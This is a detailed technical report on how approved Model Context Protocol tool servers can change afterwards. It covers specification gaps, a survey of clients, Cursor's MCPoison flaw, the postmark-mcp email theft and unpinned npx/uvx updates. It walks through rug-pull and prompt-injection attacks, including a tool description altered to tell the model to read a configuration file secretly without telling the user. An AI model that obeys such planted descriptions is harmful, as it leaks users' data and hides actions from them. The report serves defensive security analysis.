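McCaffrey considers whether a malicious server could set a very long TTL to make clients keep outdated lists, and judges the risk minimal because clients can ignore the value. An attacker swapping a definition would want a short TTL, so that the new text reaches the model soon. However, a TTL of 0 is not a sign of malice, since it is the default in the project's Python code, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

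A long TTL can prolong the harm from an intrusion. If the weather server's operator finds and removes the added instruction, a client that stored the malicious version may keep using it until the TTL runs out, unless a notification reaches the client first. If the list was `public`, a company's gateway may also keep serving the malicious version to every employee.

### Human confirmation and annotations

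The specification's recommendations on human confirmation of tool calls have not changed since 2024. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can use and show when it uses one, and clients SHOULD show the user a call's arguments before sending it.

These rules cover which tools the model has and what it does with them, but not whether a tool is still the one the user approved. A client can show that the model has access to `weather_current` by displaying the tool's name, but that display will look the same after the description changes. Clients SHOULD also log tool use for later audits, but the rule doesn't mention tool definitions, so a compliant log may record every call and still lack the earlier description.

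A stricter rule, stated as a MUST, allows clients to rely on annotations only from trusted servers. But the *Tools* page doesn't define a trusted server or specify when a server stops being one. Suppose a user trusts a file server, and months later its operator relabels its file-deletion tool as read-only. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools could accept the new label without breaking the rule, because the user still trusts the server.

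### The missing rule on re-approval

The specification doesn't explicitly require re-approval, but it has a general principle that users must explicitly consent to every operation. A user who agreed to weather reports has not agreed to send anyone their emails, so a client that silently accepts the new description arguably violates this principle. But the principle doesn't mention changes, and developers could easily disagree about whether a reworded description makes a new operation.

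The specification leaves the interface to each client's developers, which has some merit. Some agents run overnight with nobody present to answer a prompt, and asking users about every small edit would add to consent fatigue.

However, the specification could set a rule for changed tools without prescribing a prompt. The July revision already requires clients to discard certain tools without asking anyone. It lets a server mark arguments for the client to copy into the headers of its HTTP requests, where network equipment can read them. If a marking breaks the format rules, a client that communicates over HTTP MUST remove the tool from the list and SHOULD log a warning with the tool's name and the reason. A similar rule could require clients to withhold a changed tool until someone approves it, without specifying whether the user or an administrator must do so or how the client asks them.

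### What the security guidance covers

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a companion page for developers and security specialists, has no advice on changed tool definitions. It covers other attacks, such as the theft of access tokens and malicious startup commands.

The MCP specification's strictest consent rules for local servers, which date from SEP-1024, apply before the first connection. If a client offers one-click setup of a new local server, it MUST show the user the exact, full command it will run and wait for approval. The user then knows which command the client will run, but that command can start different code a month later.

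Elsewhere, the page does address the danger of later changes. Some MCP servers act as a proxy for another online service and handle the user's login to it. After the login, the user's browser passes an access code to a web address that the client registered beforehand. If a login request contains a different address and the client has not registered again, the proxy MUST reject the request. The page also lists "silent scope semantic changes without versioning" as a common mistake. A scope is a permission attached to an access token, such as permission to read files, and the mistake is to change what it allows while keeping its name. A tool that keeps its name while its description changes creates the same problem, but the page doesn't compare the two.

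Scopes can still produce a kind of re-approval. The page recommends that clients start with few permissions and request more when an operation needs them, and the user may then have to consent again. If a hosted mail server changes a tool for reading messages so that it also deletes them, and the user's token permits only reading, a server that checks scopes properly will refuse the deletion until the client obtains a new token. This resembles the browser rule for extensions that request additional permissions. Scopes don't help against the altered weather tool, because the agent collects the emails with access the user has already granted to a different server.

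The working draft of the Model Context Protocol was no better on these points in August 2026. Its security page had the same rules for setting up local servers and the same list of mistakes with scopes.

### Server Cards

A server could make changes easier to detect by publishing its tool definitions in a fixed place, where clients and outside reviewers could compare them with what the server returns. Server Cards, the subject of SEP-2127, at first seem to offer a way to do this. A Server Card is a static document that describes a hosted server to clients before they connect, typically found at a standard web address on the server's own site.

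But the cards leave out the tools. David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who helps lead the group responsible for the cards, posted an early implementation in May 2026 under the username dsp-ant. In *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)*, dsp-ant (2026) explains that the omission is deliberate. The card tells a client how to reach the weather server, but the client still has to request the tool list to learn what `weather_current` does. The cards are meant for discovery, and Model Context Protocol's *Server Card Charter* limits the group's work largely to the cards' format and how clients find them.

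SEP-2127 has since reached final status, but as an extension rather than part of the core protocol. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes all extensions as optional and disabled by default, so a client supports Server Cards only if its developers choose to. Even a card that listed tools would be a weak safeguard on its own, because whoever controls the server's website could change the card and the tools together.

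## What do agent clients do when an approved tool changes?

Most agent clients that researchers have examined start using a changed tool without asking the user again. The MCP specification has no rule on re-approval, so each client's developers decide what to do, and some do not document their decision.

### A survey of eight products

For the SchemaCaps paper, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026: four finished applications, one security scanner and three software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for building clients. They wanted to know what each product does when an approved tool's input schema widens, meaning that the tool starts to accept new arguments or values.

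For the products they could run, the researchers wrote a test server with a tool named `read_file`, which at first could only read files in a sandbox, an enclosed area. Mid-session, the server dropped this restriction and added an argument named `webhookUrl`, a web address the tool could send data to. It kept the tool's name and description and sent a list-changed notification. The client then fetched the new list and called the tool with a value that only the new schema allows. A client that required re-approval would have stopped before that call.

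| Product | Version | Evidence | Response to the widened tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | 1.31.0 | Test and source code | Sends the call without comparing the definitions |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Test and source code | Sends the call |
| Vercel AI SDK | 7.0.123 | Test and source code | Gives no warning by default; an optional check reports a change |
| mcp-scan (scanner) | 0.4.2 | Test and source code | Gives no warning, because it compares only descriptions |
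| VS Code, agent mode | 1.139.1 | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
| Claude Code | 2.1.285 | Documentation | Loads the new list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | 2.16120.0 | Documentation | Not determinable |
| Cursor | 3.22 | Documentation | Not determinable |

Ameur and colleagues could determine the behavior of six products, and none asked for re-approval when a tool changed. According to their documentation, Claude Desktop has users approve each tool, and Cursor asks for approval by default but lets users exempt tools by name. Neither product's documentation explains what happens when a tool changes.

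The evidence is strongest for the SDKs, but an SDK has no approval dialog. The application built on it has to ask the user, so the application's developer must also write the code that compares a tool's current definition with the approved one. Both MCP SDKs pass on a list-changed notification only if the developer has written code to receive it, and even then they do not identify what changed. Shaikh and Montaruli read eleven agent frameworks and found the same.

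The evidence is weaker for the four applications that people use directly, because Ameur and colleagues ran none of them. They read the source code of Microsoft's code editor VS Code and relied on documentation for the other three, which they warn may not match how the products behave. They also left out ChatGPT and Google's Gemini CLI, and they tested only one kind of change, in which a tool's schema widens but its description stays the same.

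### A small test of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Cline

A blog post, *I built a security scanner that attacks you*, provides some evidence about the two products whose behavior the survey could not determine. Its author wrote a server named CodeGuard, which searches a programmer's files for exposed passwords and vulnerable packages. After three normal uses of its report tool, the server added an instruction to the tool's description, telling the model to read a configuration file and not to mention this to the user.

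Claude Desktop and Cursor warned the user before they called the tool. Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs inside VS Code, displayed the new description, including the malicious instruction, in its approval dialog. It gave no warning, but its model did not follow the instruction. None of the three clients showed the user what had changed or asked for a new approval.

The author attributes the warnings to the models, which recognized the new text as a prompt injection. Claude Desktop and Cursor gave a similar warning about another tool whose description was malicious from the start, so they were reacting to suspicious text rather than to a change. A model would have had much less to notice in the widened `read_file` tool because its description stayed the same.

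Models do not reliably catch suspicious behavior either. Yang and colleagues' rug pull nearly always succeeded on Claude Desktop and Cursor, though they used a different server and attack. The blog post gives only one result per client for each attack.

Claude Desktop did recognize CodeGuard in a later conversation, before the server had attacked again. Its memory feature, which carries information between conversations, had stored what happened the first time. The author points out that this protection is accidental and that an attacker who could tamper with the memory might suppress the warning.

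*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of seven clients with malicious tool definitions. Five had no static validation, a check of the definition against fixed rules before the model reads it. Cline and Claude Code display tool descriptions on a settings page during setup, but to notice a later change there, a user would have to return to the page and remember the earlier wording.

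### Approvals stored under a name

When a user tells a client to always allow `weather_current`, the client has to store that decision. A simplified record might look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "weather",
  "tool": "weather_current",
  "decision": "always allow"
}
```

Before each later call, the client finds this record by matching the names and skips the approval prompt. The record doesn't include the tool's description or schema, so it still matches after either changes.

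This explains most of the survey's results. VS Code derives a tool's internal identifier from its name, and Claude Code's permission rules and Cursor's list of exempted tools also identify tools by name. ChatGPT's settings can be broader still. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, since June 2026 users have been able to choose whether connected apps always ask for permission, ask before making any change, or ask only before important changes. Users can set this for all apps at once or for each app separately, so the choice isn't tied to a particular version of a tool.

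Developers have good reasons to tie permissions to tool names. The client already needs the name to call the tool, and a person can easily read it or type it into a settings file. Users also expect a permission to stay in place when a spelling mistake in the tool's description is corrected.

A client could keep the name and add a digest of the definition the user approved:

```json
{
  "server": "weather",
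  "tool": "weather_current",
  "definitionDigest": "4be1...",
  "decision": "always allow"
}
```

The client would then ask for approval again after every edit, even a harmless one. To reduce the number of requests, Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a new schema gives the agent more freedom than the approved one.

### The changed launch command in Cursor

The best-documented failure of an approval stored under a name is a flaw in Cursor, listed in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-54136. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe in *CVE-2025-54136* how they found it for the security company Check Point, which calls it MCPoison.

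A client needs a launch configuration to start a local tool server. The configuration contains the server's name, the command that starts the server and any arguments for that command. Cursor can read launch configurations from a file in a project's folder. Programmers who work together usually share such a folder through a repository, a common store from which each downloads the others' changes.

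Whenever a user opened a project, Cursor read this file and asked for approval of any entry it had not seen before. It stored the approval under the entry's name and did not check whether the command or its arguments had changed since. An attack would go like this:

1. An attacker who can edit the shared repository adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the prompt and approves the entry.
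3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the entry's name.
4. The colleague downloads the latest changes or reopens the project, and Cursor runs the new command without a prompt. It does so again every time the project is opened.

In their demonstration, Charikov's team replaced the harmless command with one that gave them remote control of the colleague's computer. The attacker gets the same access as the colleague, which on a programmer's machine often includes source code and passwords for online services. Cursor said in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that an attacker could also edit the file directly on the target's machine. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

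Check Point reported the problem to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the vulnerability, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a prompt, and the new command could not run until the user approved it. Tenable's *FAQ CVE-2025-54135 CVE-2025-54136 vulnerabilities in Cursor CurXecute MCPoison* states that attackers had not exploited the vulnerability before its disclosure.

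Other sources often present the case as an attack through tool descriptions. Zealynx's *Cursor MCPoison tool descriptor injection (CVE-2025-54136)*, an entry in a library of AI security incidents, attributes it to malicious descriptions that steer the agent. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) lists it among the flaws that hidden injections exploit, but also mentions the altered configuration and the one-time approval.

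In the attack that Charikov and colleagues describe, Cursor itself ran the new command when the user opened the project. No tool description changed, and the attacker did not need to mislead a model, so even a model that recognized every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. Comparing the stored command with the new one solved the problem.

Cursor's fix covers changes to the text of the launch configuration, but not changes to the program the command starts or to the tool definitions that program returns. Asking again after every edit is also easier to justify for a launch command, which a project seldom needs to change, than for tool definitions. More than a year after the fix, Ameur and colleagues found nothing in Cursor's documentation about changes to tool definitions.

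### Clients that ignore list-changed notifications

Some clients ignore list-changed notifications, so they keep using the old tool definitions for the rest of a session. The blog post *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* describes this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The author used Dictator, a server that offers only a setup tool at first and adds the others after setup. Dictator sent the notification, but its new tools did not appear until the author reconnected the server by hand.

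In a February 2026 update, the author reports that Claude Code has handled these notifications correctly since version 2.1.0. Two other coding agents, Crush and Opencode, also do. The author offered a fix for OpenAI's Codex as well, but OpenAI closed the proposal because it accepts outside code only by invitation.

A thread on Cursor's user forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, reports the same problem in Cursor's command-line version. A test server started with one tool and added a second when the agent called the first. The second tool stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. The thread's first post says that Claude Code behaves the same way, which contradicts the blog post's update. The documentation for Claude Code 2.1.285, as Ameur and colleagues read it, supports the update.

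Both complaints describe this as a defect, because honest servers have uses for a changing list. A server can offer few tools at first to save space in the model's context, or wait until the user logs in to offer tools for that account. Servers that add tools when the agent calls another tool may now need another method, since the July 2026 specification forbids lists that change as a side effect of other requests.

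A client that ignores notifications delays an attack. The malicious descriptions from productivity-suite, the server that swapped its definitions after three calls, would not reach the model until the client next requested the tool list.

When the client next requests the tool list, usually because the user has restarted it or reconnected the server, it accepts the new definitions without comparing them to the old ones. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack worked this way and needed no notification. As with a stored list, calls made during the session still run the server's current code, and the client misses legitimate fixes to a definition.

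The delay is also likely to disappear as clients improve. Users complain when new tools do not appear, and developers respond by supporting notifications, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Unless the client also compares old and new definitions, this support lets a swapped definition reach the model sooner.

### Vercel's optional comparison

The Vercel AI SDK, a library for building AI applications from the web hosting company Vercel, can compare definitions if a developer sets this up. Socket, which tracks changes in published software packages, shows the code that Vercel added in version 7.0.19. It consists of two functions:

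- `fingerprintTools` computes a digest for each tool from its description, input schema and title.
- `detectToolDrift` compares two sets of digests and lists the tools that the server has added, removed or changed.

A developer would run the first function when someone reviews the tools, and save the result. At the start of each later session, the application would compute new digests and compare them with the saved ones. If the server had added a `webhookUrl` argument to `weather_current`, the second function would list the tool as changed. In the test by Ameur and colleagues, the check reported the widened `read_file` tool once they had turned the check on.

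The first function puts the fields of each definition in a fixed order before computing the digest, so a server can rearrange them without causing a false alarm. But the digest leaves out annotations, so the check won't detect a change if a server only relabels a file-deletion tool as read-only.

The result also doesn't indicate which part of a definition changed or whether the change is harmful. Vercel leaves the application to save the first set of digests and decide how to handle a difference. The application could block the tool, show the user both versions or just log the difference. Applications that never call the two functions get no protection from them.

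Vercel also offers a program, mcp-to-ai-sdk, that copies tool definitions from a server into an application's own code. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers with mcp-to-ai-sdk* explains that the developer then controls which tools exist and how they are described. The model reads the copy, so it doesn't see a new description on the server unless the developer generates the definitions again. The developer can then review the differences like any other code change. The application still calls the original server, so the tools' behavior can change even if the copied definitions don't.

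### The check that mcp-scan dropped

Invariant Labs released a scanner with a similar check four days after publishing the WhatsApp attack. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), users start the scanner with a single command. It finds the tool servers in a client's configuration, connects to them and searches their tool descriptions for malicious instructions. It also stored a digest of each description and compared it with the current text at the next scan. If they differed, the user got warning W003, which Invariant Labs' *Issue code reference* explains as a possible rug pull.

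The check covered only the description, so mcp-scan gave no warning in the test by Ameur and colleagues, where the server changed the schema and left the description alone. The check also ran only when the user started a scan, so a changed description could influence the agent until the next scan.

The scanner is now called Agent Scan and belongs to the security company Snyk. Ameur and colleagues report that version 0.4.6 removed the check that compared tool descriptions, but they don't say why. Users who rely on the 2025 announcement may expect a protection that current versions lack.

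Agent Scan has to run local servers to retrieve their tool definitions, but it asks for consent before starting them. Snyk's *Agent Scan* tells users to decline any server with an unfamiliar or suspicious command. As in Cursor's repaired approval prompt, the user judges the command rather than the tools the server provides.

### Frozen definitions in ChatGPT

OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT describes how it holds back changed definitions. The procedure depends on how the server is connected.

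| Type of connection | Definition that ChatGPT uses | How a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Custom server that a user connects directly | The one from the last refresh | The user selects Refresh |
| Custom server that a company publishes to its staff | A saved copy from the last approval | An administrator reviews and publishes the update |
| Plugin in OpenAI's public directory | The last one that passed OpenAI's checks | OpenAI's automated checks pass the update |

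For the first type, OpenAI's *Connect ChatGPT* tells developers to select Refresh after changing a tool and then start a new conversation. The manual refresh stops a server from swapping a definition on its own, but the user who refreshes still has to notice any differences.

Companies get the closest thing to re-approval. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that when an administrator first approves a server, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" copy of its tools and their inputs. If the server's developer later changes them, the changes do not take effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, the administrator sees the differences between the old and new versions of a tool, and ChatGPT leaves newly added tools off by default.

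In Microsoft's invoice scenario, this procedure would have kept the altered description from the agent until an administrator had a chance to read it. However, ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a server's tools change. If the change is compatible with the saved copy, such as a new optional argument, calls may continue to work. Otherwise, users may get an error message that doesn't mention an update. An administrator may therefore first hear of a change from colleagues whose tool has stopped working, and feel pressure to approve the new version quickly.

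OpenAI used to lock the tool definitions of public plugins. A forum thread, *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, quotes the earlier guideline that developers had to resubmit an app for review if they wanted to change a tool's name, signature or description. In another thread, *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer called jbrodriguez asked why a small change to one description had not appeared in ChatGPT, and learned that it needed a new submission.

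OpenAI now automatically scans the servers of published plugins every day to check any changes to their tools, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. Developers can request an extra scan after an update. Users keep a tool's old definition until the new one passes. A developer whose update fails can correct it or appeal to OpenAI's review team.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a notes plugin whose developer simultaneously adds a tool for creating notes, adds a folder argument to the search tool and deletes the archiving tool. The next scan removes the archiving tool immediately. If the new tool passes the checks but the search update does not, users can create notes but still have the old search tool, without the folder argument.

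The scans cover annotations, which Vercel's digest leaves out. They also cover server instructions, the general guidance a server can send on using its tools. ChatGPT began reading these instructions in May 2026. A client that compared only tool definitions would miss a malicious change to the instructions.

For public plugins, OpenAI's checks replace a second approval by the user. This spares users the prompts, but they have to trust OpenAI to recognize a harmful description. They may also disagree with OpenAI about what is acceptable. For example, a new tool argument could pass the checks because it is safe for most people, even though a particular user would not want to share the information it would contain.

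The server itself can still change despite the saved copy in a company's workspace and the checks on public plugins. OpenAI tells plugin developers that it keeps the definition but not a copy of the server's program, and that changes to the server take effect before a scan can discover or approve them.

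## How do locally installed servers change through updates?

A local server's code changes only when something updates it, and the launch command often does. Many clients start local servers with npx or uvx, which download a program and run it in one step. npx is part of npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, and uvx is part of uv, a package manager for Python. If the command doesn't name an exact version, the same configuration entry can start different code from one week to the next.

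### What a launch command downloads

An ordinary configuration entry for a local weather server looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/weather-server"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first launch goes like this:

1. The client reads the entry and runs the command.
2. npx looks for a copy of the package in the current project and among the programs installed for the whole machine, and finds none.
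3. npx asks npm's public package registry for the version labeled `latest`, which is normally the newest. It downloads this version and the libraries it depends on into a folder in npm's cache.
4. npx starts the server, and the client requests the tool list.

The `-y` flag tells npx to install the package without asking. Leaving it out makes no difference here because the client uses npx's input to send messages to the server, and according to npm's documentation, npx assumes "yes" whenever its input doesn't come from a terminal. Current versions of npm block installation scripts that nobody has approved, but this is little protection when the server's own code starts moments later.

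The client runs the whole command again at each start, as a Cursor log in the forum thread *@shopify/dev-mcp fails with "shopify-dev-mcp: command not found" in Cursor IDE* shows. npx then compares its cached version of the package with the registry's current one, a check that npm (2026) describes in the notes to a code change. If they match, npx starts the cached copy, but if the weather server's author published a new version overnight, npx downloads and starts that one.

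Older versions of npx were less predictable. In the discussion under BethGriggs's *[BUG] npx behavior in CI environments*, users of npm 7 found that npx kept running an old cached copy. jeff-an (2024) reported a similar problem in *[BUG] npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match*, where npx ignored newer releases within a requested range of versions, but only on some machines. A maintainer replied that users who want the newest version should give the package name alone. npm's *Releases* (2025) lists a fix for version ranges in release 11.2.0.

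uvx treats its cache differently. Astral's documentation for uv explains that uvx fetches the newest version at the first launch and then keeps using the cached copy, even after a new release.

| Package in the command | First launch | Later launches |
|---|---|---|
| npx, name only | Newest version, unless the project already has a copy | Newest version at each launch |
| npx, name with `@latest` | Newest version | Newest version at each launch |
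| uvx, name only | Newest version, unless the user has installed the program permanently | The cached version, until someone clears or refreshes the cache |
| uvx, name with `@latest` | Newest version | Newest version at each launch |
| Either, name with an exact version | That version | That version |

However, a command that doesn't specify a version may not fetch a recent one. In June 2026, Microsoft reported that an agent had run npx to set up a software project on a machine with an unsuitable version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Without warning, npx used a release from July 2020, twelve versions behind the newest, because it was compatible with the installed version of Node, and the agent didn't notice. In the same way, npx could run an old version of a tool server with similar requirements, which would still have any security flaws its author has since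 fixed.

### Dependencies under an exact version

A user can pin the weather server by adding a version to its name, as in `@example/weather-server@1.4.2`, which stops npx from moving to version 1.4.3. Mack Chi's guide *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends this and calls it "the entire fix", but it pins only the server's own package, and most servers depend on several others.

The fake email package postmark-mcp is a typical example. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces its dependency list, which contains five libraries, each with a range of versions. The range for MCP's TypeScript SDK is `^1.12.1`, which permits version 1.12.1 and any later version below 2.0.0. Someone who installs an exact version of this server still gets the newest permitted SDK version that day. The libraries have their own dependencies, usually with ranges too.

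On a single machine, these libraries may stay the same for a long time. npx checks only whether it already has the package named in the command, so it reuses the cached folder, including the libraries. They can change when the user clears the cache, switches to another version of the server or sets up a new computer. Two colleagues with identical configuration entries may therefore run different code, and a security review of one installation doesn't fully cover the other.

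A lockfile closes this gap by recording the exact version of every package in an installation, including the dependencies of dependencies, normally with a digest of each download. The one-line command in the weather example doesn't use a lockfile. But npx looks for an installed copy in the current project before downloading one, so a user can install the server in a project with a lockfile and have the client start it from there.

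A container image packages the server with its libraries and most of the operating system files it needs. Docker, the best-known program for running containers, can identify an image by a tag or a digest. A tag such as `latest` or `1.4.2` is a label that the publisher can move to another image, whereas a digest always refers to the same image.

| Method | What it fixes | What can still change | How a security fix arrives |
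|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The server's own package | Its libraries, at each fresh installation | Someone edits the version |
| Lockfile | The server and all its libraries | Node or Python, and the operating system | Someone updates the lockfile |
| Image by digest | All files in the image | Anything the server downloads while running | Someone builds a new image and changes the digest |

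None of these methods controls an online service that the server relies on, such as a forecast provider.

The official MCP Registry is a public catalog of tool servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning Published MCP Servers*, it rejects version ranges such as `^1.2.3`, and authors can't change an entry's version or other details after publishing it. A client that builds its launch command from such an entry can use an exact version. But the rule applies only to the entry, so a package listed as 1.2.3 can still declare its own dependencies as ranges.

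### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, an update turned a working email server into one that stole users' mail. The Hacker News reported that researchers had described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark kept the code for its MCP server in a public GitHub repository. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, a developer copied this code and published it on npm under the same name Postmark used, postmark-mcp. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

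| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | The developer publishes the first version |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 begins to copy emails; version 1.0.18 follows the same day |
| 25 September | Koi publishes its report; the package is no longer on npm |
| 26 September | OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the package as malicious |

The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied (BCC) outgoing emails to an address controlled by the developer. The other recipients couldn't see this. The emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

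Koi writes that the server copied every email, but in the version 1.0.18 code that Snyk published, only one of the two tools for sending mail has the extra line. That tool sends ordinary messages, and the other sends messages based on a template.

The change was invisible to clients because the tools kept their names, descriptions and input schemas. The blind copy was not an argument of the call, so even a prompt that showed every argument in full would have looked normal. Users who started the server with npx without specifying a version got the new code at their next launch, but users who had pinned version 1.0.15 did not.

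Koi and Postmark both stress the trust that the developer built over fifteen versions, but according to Snyk's timeline, only about two days passed between the first version and the malicious one. Koi speculates that the developer may have run into money trouble or accepted a bribe. The copied name and the short delay are at least as consistent with a theft planned from the start.

Nobody knows how much mail the developer received. Koi's estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% of them were in active use, each at a different organization. It then assumes that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

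1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organizations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the number of downloads was measured, and it is a poor guide to the number of users because one company can download a package many times, as can automated systems that copy or scan new releases. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of about 1,643 downloads before the removal, so the weekly figure covers nearly all downloads. Koi, Postmark and Snyk do not name any affected organization.

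Koi contacted the developer and got no answer, but the developer deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new downloads, but copies already on users' machines could keep sending mail to the same address. Postmark advised users to delete the package, search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

### How many configurations leave the version open

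*Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined public configuration files for coding agents. Of the 1,063 setups that connected to MCP servers, 260 (24.5%) listed at least one package without an exact version. The researchers reviewed the automated findings and excluded cases such as test files and templates.

The security vendor MCProtect found a much higher share, 63 of 101 server configurations (62%). It reports that the documentation for nearly all npm-based servers gives the npx command without a version, so many users probably copy it as is. MCProtect counted individual servers, whereas the earlier figure counts whole setups, which may contain only hosted servers.

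MCProtect's figure may be too low. MCProtect counted most servers launched with uvx as clean because they don't use npm, but a uvx command that doesn't specify a version is also unpinned. Neither figure measures how many of the pinned servers have dependencies that can change. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a larger dataset, contains 9,200 server entries from public projects but leaves the share of pinned packages to later research.

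### Consent under SEP-1024

SEP-1024, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, is the MCP rule that comes closest to covering these launch commands. Delimarsky (2025) was concerned that an attacker could hide a harmful command in a link that sets up a local server with one click. The rule therefore requires a client to show the full command, warn that running it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve or cancel it.

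The rule applies before "any command to install or configure a local MCP server". According to Delimarsky's notes on adopting the rule, only new installations need consent, and existing servers continue to work normally. A strict reader could still argue that the client must ask again whenever a launch would download a new version, because with npx the command that starts the server also installs it. But a client can't tell from the command alone whether npx is about to download anything.

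SEP-1024 therefore doesn't require consent to later updates. Whether the first consent covers them depends on the command. A user who approves npx with only a package name has technically agreed to run whatever npm offers under that name in the future, although few people would read the dialog that way. If the command includes an exact version, the user consents to something much more definite, but SEP-1024 doesn't require an exact version.

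Delimarsky lists protection against supply-chain attacks among the benefits, because users can see the installation command. In the postmark-mcp case, the command was the same before and after the theft began, so neither seeing it nor the check that Cursor added after CVE-2025-54136 would have helped. Delimarsky acknowledges some remaining risks, such as users approving a harmful command despite the warning, but doesn't mention updates. The Model Context Protocol project's index of SEPs, which includes proposals up to October 2026, has no title that refers to updates of installed servers.

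A stricter rule could require clients to check which version npx has selected and ask the user to approve any change. But with frequent releases, these prompts would add to consent fatigue.

### The case for automatic updates

Most updates are legitimate, and some fix security flaws. If the weather server has a flaw that lets a malicious forecast run commands on the user's machine, a client that launches it with npx and no version gets the fix the next time it starts. A user who pinned the flawed version keeps it until someone edits the configuration. A uvx command without a version has the drawbacks of both approaches, because it can keep a flawed copy in the cache for months and then move to an unreviewed release when someone clears the cache.

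Users who pin a server also need a way to find out about fixes. In ordinary software projects, automated tools check the list of dependencies for outdated or vulnerable ones. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that this is harder for MCP servers because projects don't keep their server lists in a standard file. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the projects that use a configuration file. The study also notes that MCP servers have no vulnerability database of their own, although general ones such as OSV cover some of them, including postmark-mcp.

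Updates can also break a server by accident. In mwom's *Getting 404 when trying to connect to the Shopify Dev MCP*, a user reported that Shopify's server for developers no longer started. The command requested the `latest` version, which needed a library that npm couldn't find. Shopify's staff suggested using version 1.2.0 temporarily and soon released a fix in version 1.3.2. Requesting an exact version would have prevented the user's failure, but users who kept `latest` in the command got the fix automatically.

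### Waiting before adopting a release

A compromise is to install new versions automatically, but only after they have been public for a few days. The delay gives security companies and other users time to discover a harmful release.

npm has a setting for this called `min-release-age`, which also applies to npx. pnpm, an alternative to npm, now has a waiting period by default, as *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) notes in its tests of the program. For uvx, Willison, in *Using uvx in GitHub Actions in a cache-friendly way*, describes setting a cutoff date, so that uvx selects the newest version available on that day. The user has to move a fixed date forward by hand to receive later fixes.

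The length of the wait would have mattered in the postmark-mcp case. The malicious version appeared on 17 September, and the package was gone by 25 September. With a three-day wait, a user could have received the malicious code from 20 September and been exposed for about five days. A seven-day wait would have reduced the exposure to about a day, and a ten-day wait would have prevented it.

Delaying updates can work even if everyone does it, because security companies can find harmful code before it has any victims. Koi's automated system flagged version 1.0.16 after detecting a change in the package's behavior. But an attacker who knows the usual delay can add a date trigger that keeps the harmful code inactive for longer, so a scanner would have to recognize the code before it has done anything.

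The wait also delays security fixes, and a published fix may show attackers where the flaw is. npm therefore lets users exempt trusted packages from the waiting period. But Sanjays2402 reported in *fix(libnpmexec): honor min-release-age-exclude in npx* (July 2026) that npx ignored these exemptions. If a user requested an exact version that was still too new, npx stopped with an error, even if the package was exempt. To get an urgent fix for a server launched with npx, the user had to shorten or turn off the waiting period.

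## What happens when a trusted server changes hands?

An approval stays in force when someone else takes control of a tool server. The client stores the approval under a name, a package or an address, and none of these identifies a person. Suppose a developer called Alice publishes the weather server. Her users' clients may rely on any of the following:

| What the client relies on | Example | Who controls it |
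|---|---|---|
| Name in the official MCP Registry | `io.github.alice/weather-server` | Whoever can log in to the GitHub account `alice` |
| Package | `@example/weather-server` | Whoever can publish under that name on npm |
| Address | `https://weather.example.com/mcp` | Whoever holds the domain `example.com` |

Alice can sell control of her server or give it away, a thief can take it, and a stranger can claim it if she abandons it. Her users may have been right to trust her when they approved the server. The postmark-mcp theft was different, because the same developer published the package throughout.

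### Sales and handovers

Alice might sell the weather server to a company, or pass it to a volunteer when she loses interest. The new owner can then publish updates, and the approvals users gave Alice's server remain in effect. A client that launches the package without specifying an exact version will download the new owner's next release just as it would have downloaded Alice's. If the server is hosted, the client receives no sign of the handover.

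Trusted plugins for WordPress, a program that runs many websites, have already become harmful after changing hands. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) mentions an attacker who bought a plugin company with more than 20,000 active installations and then published new versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. The website owners had chosen the plugins under the previous owner and the backdoor arrived as an update, so the attacker did not have to steal a password or persuade anyone to install anything.

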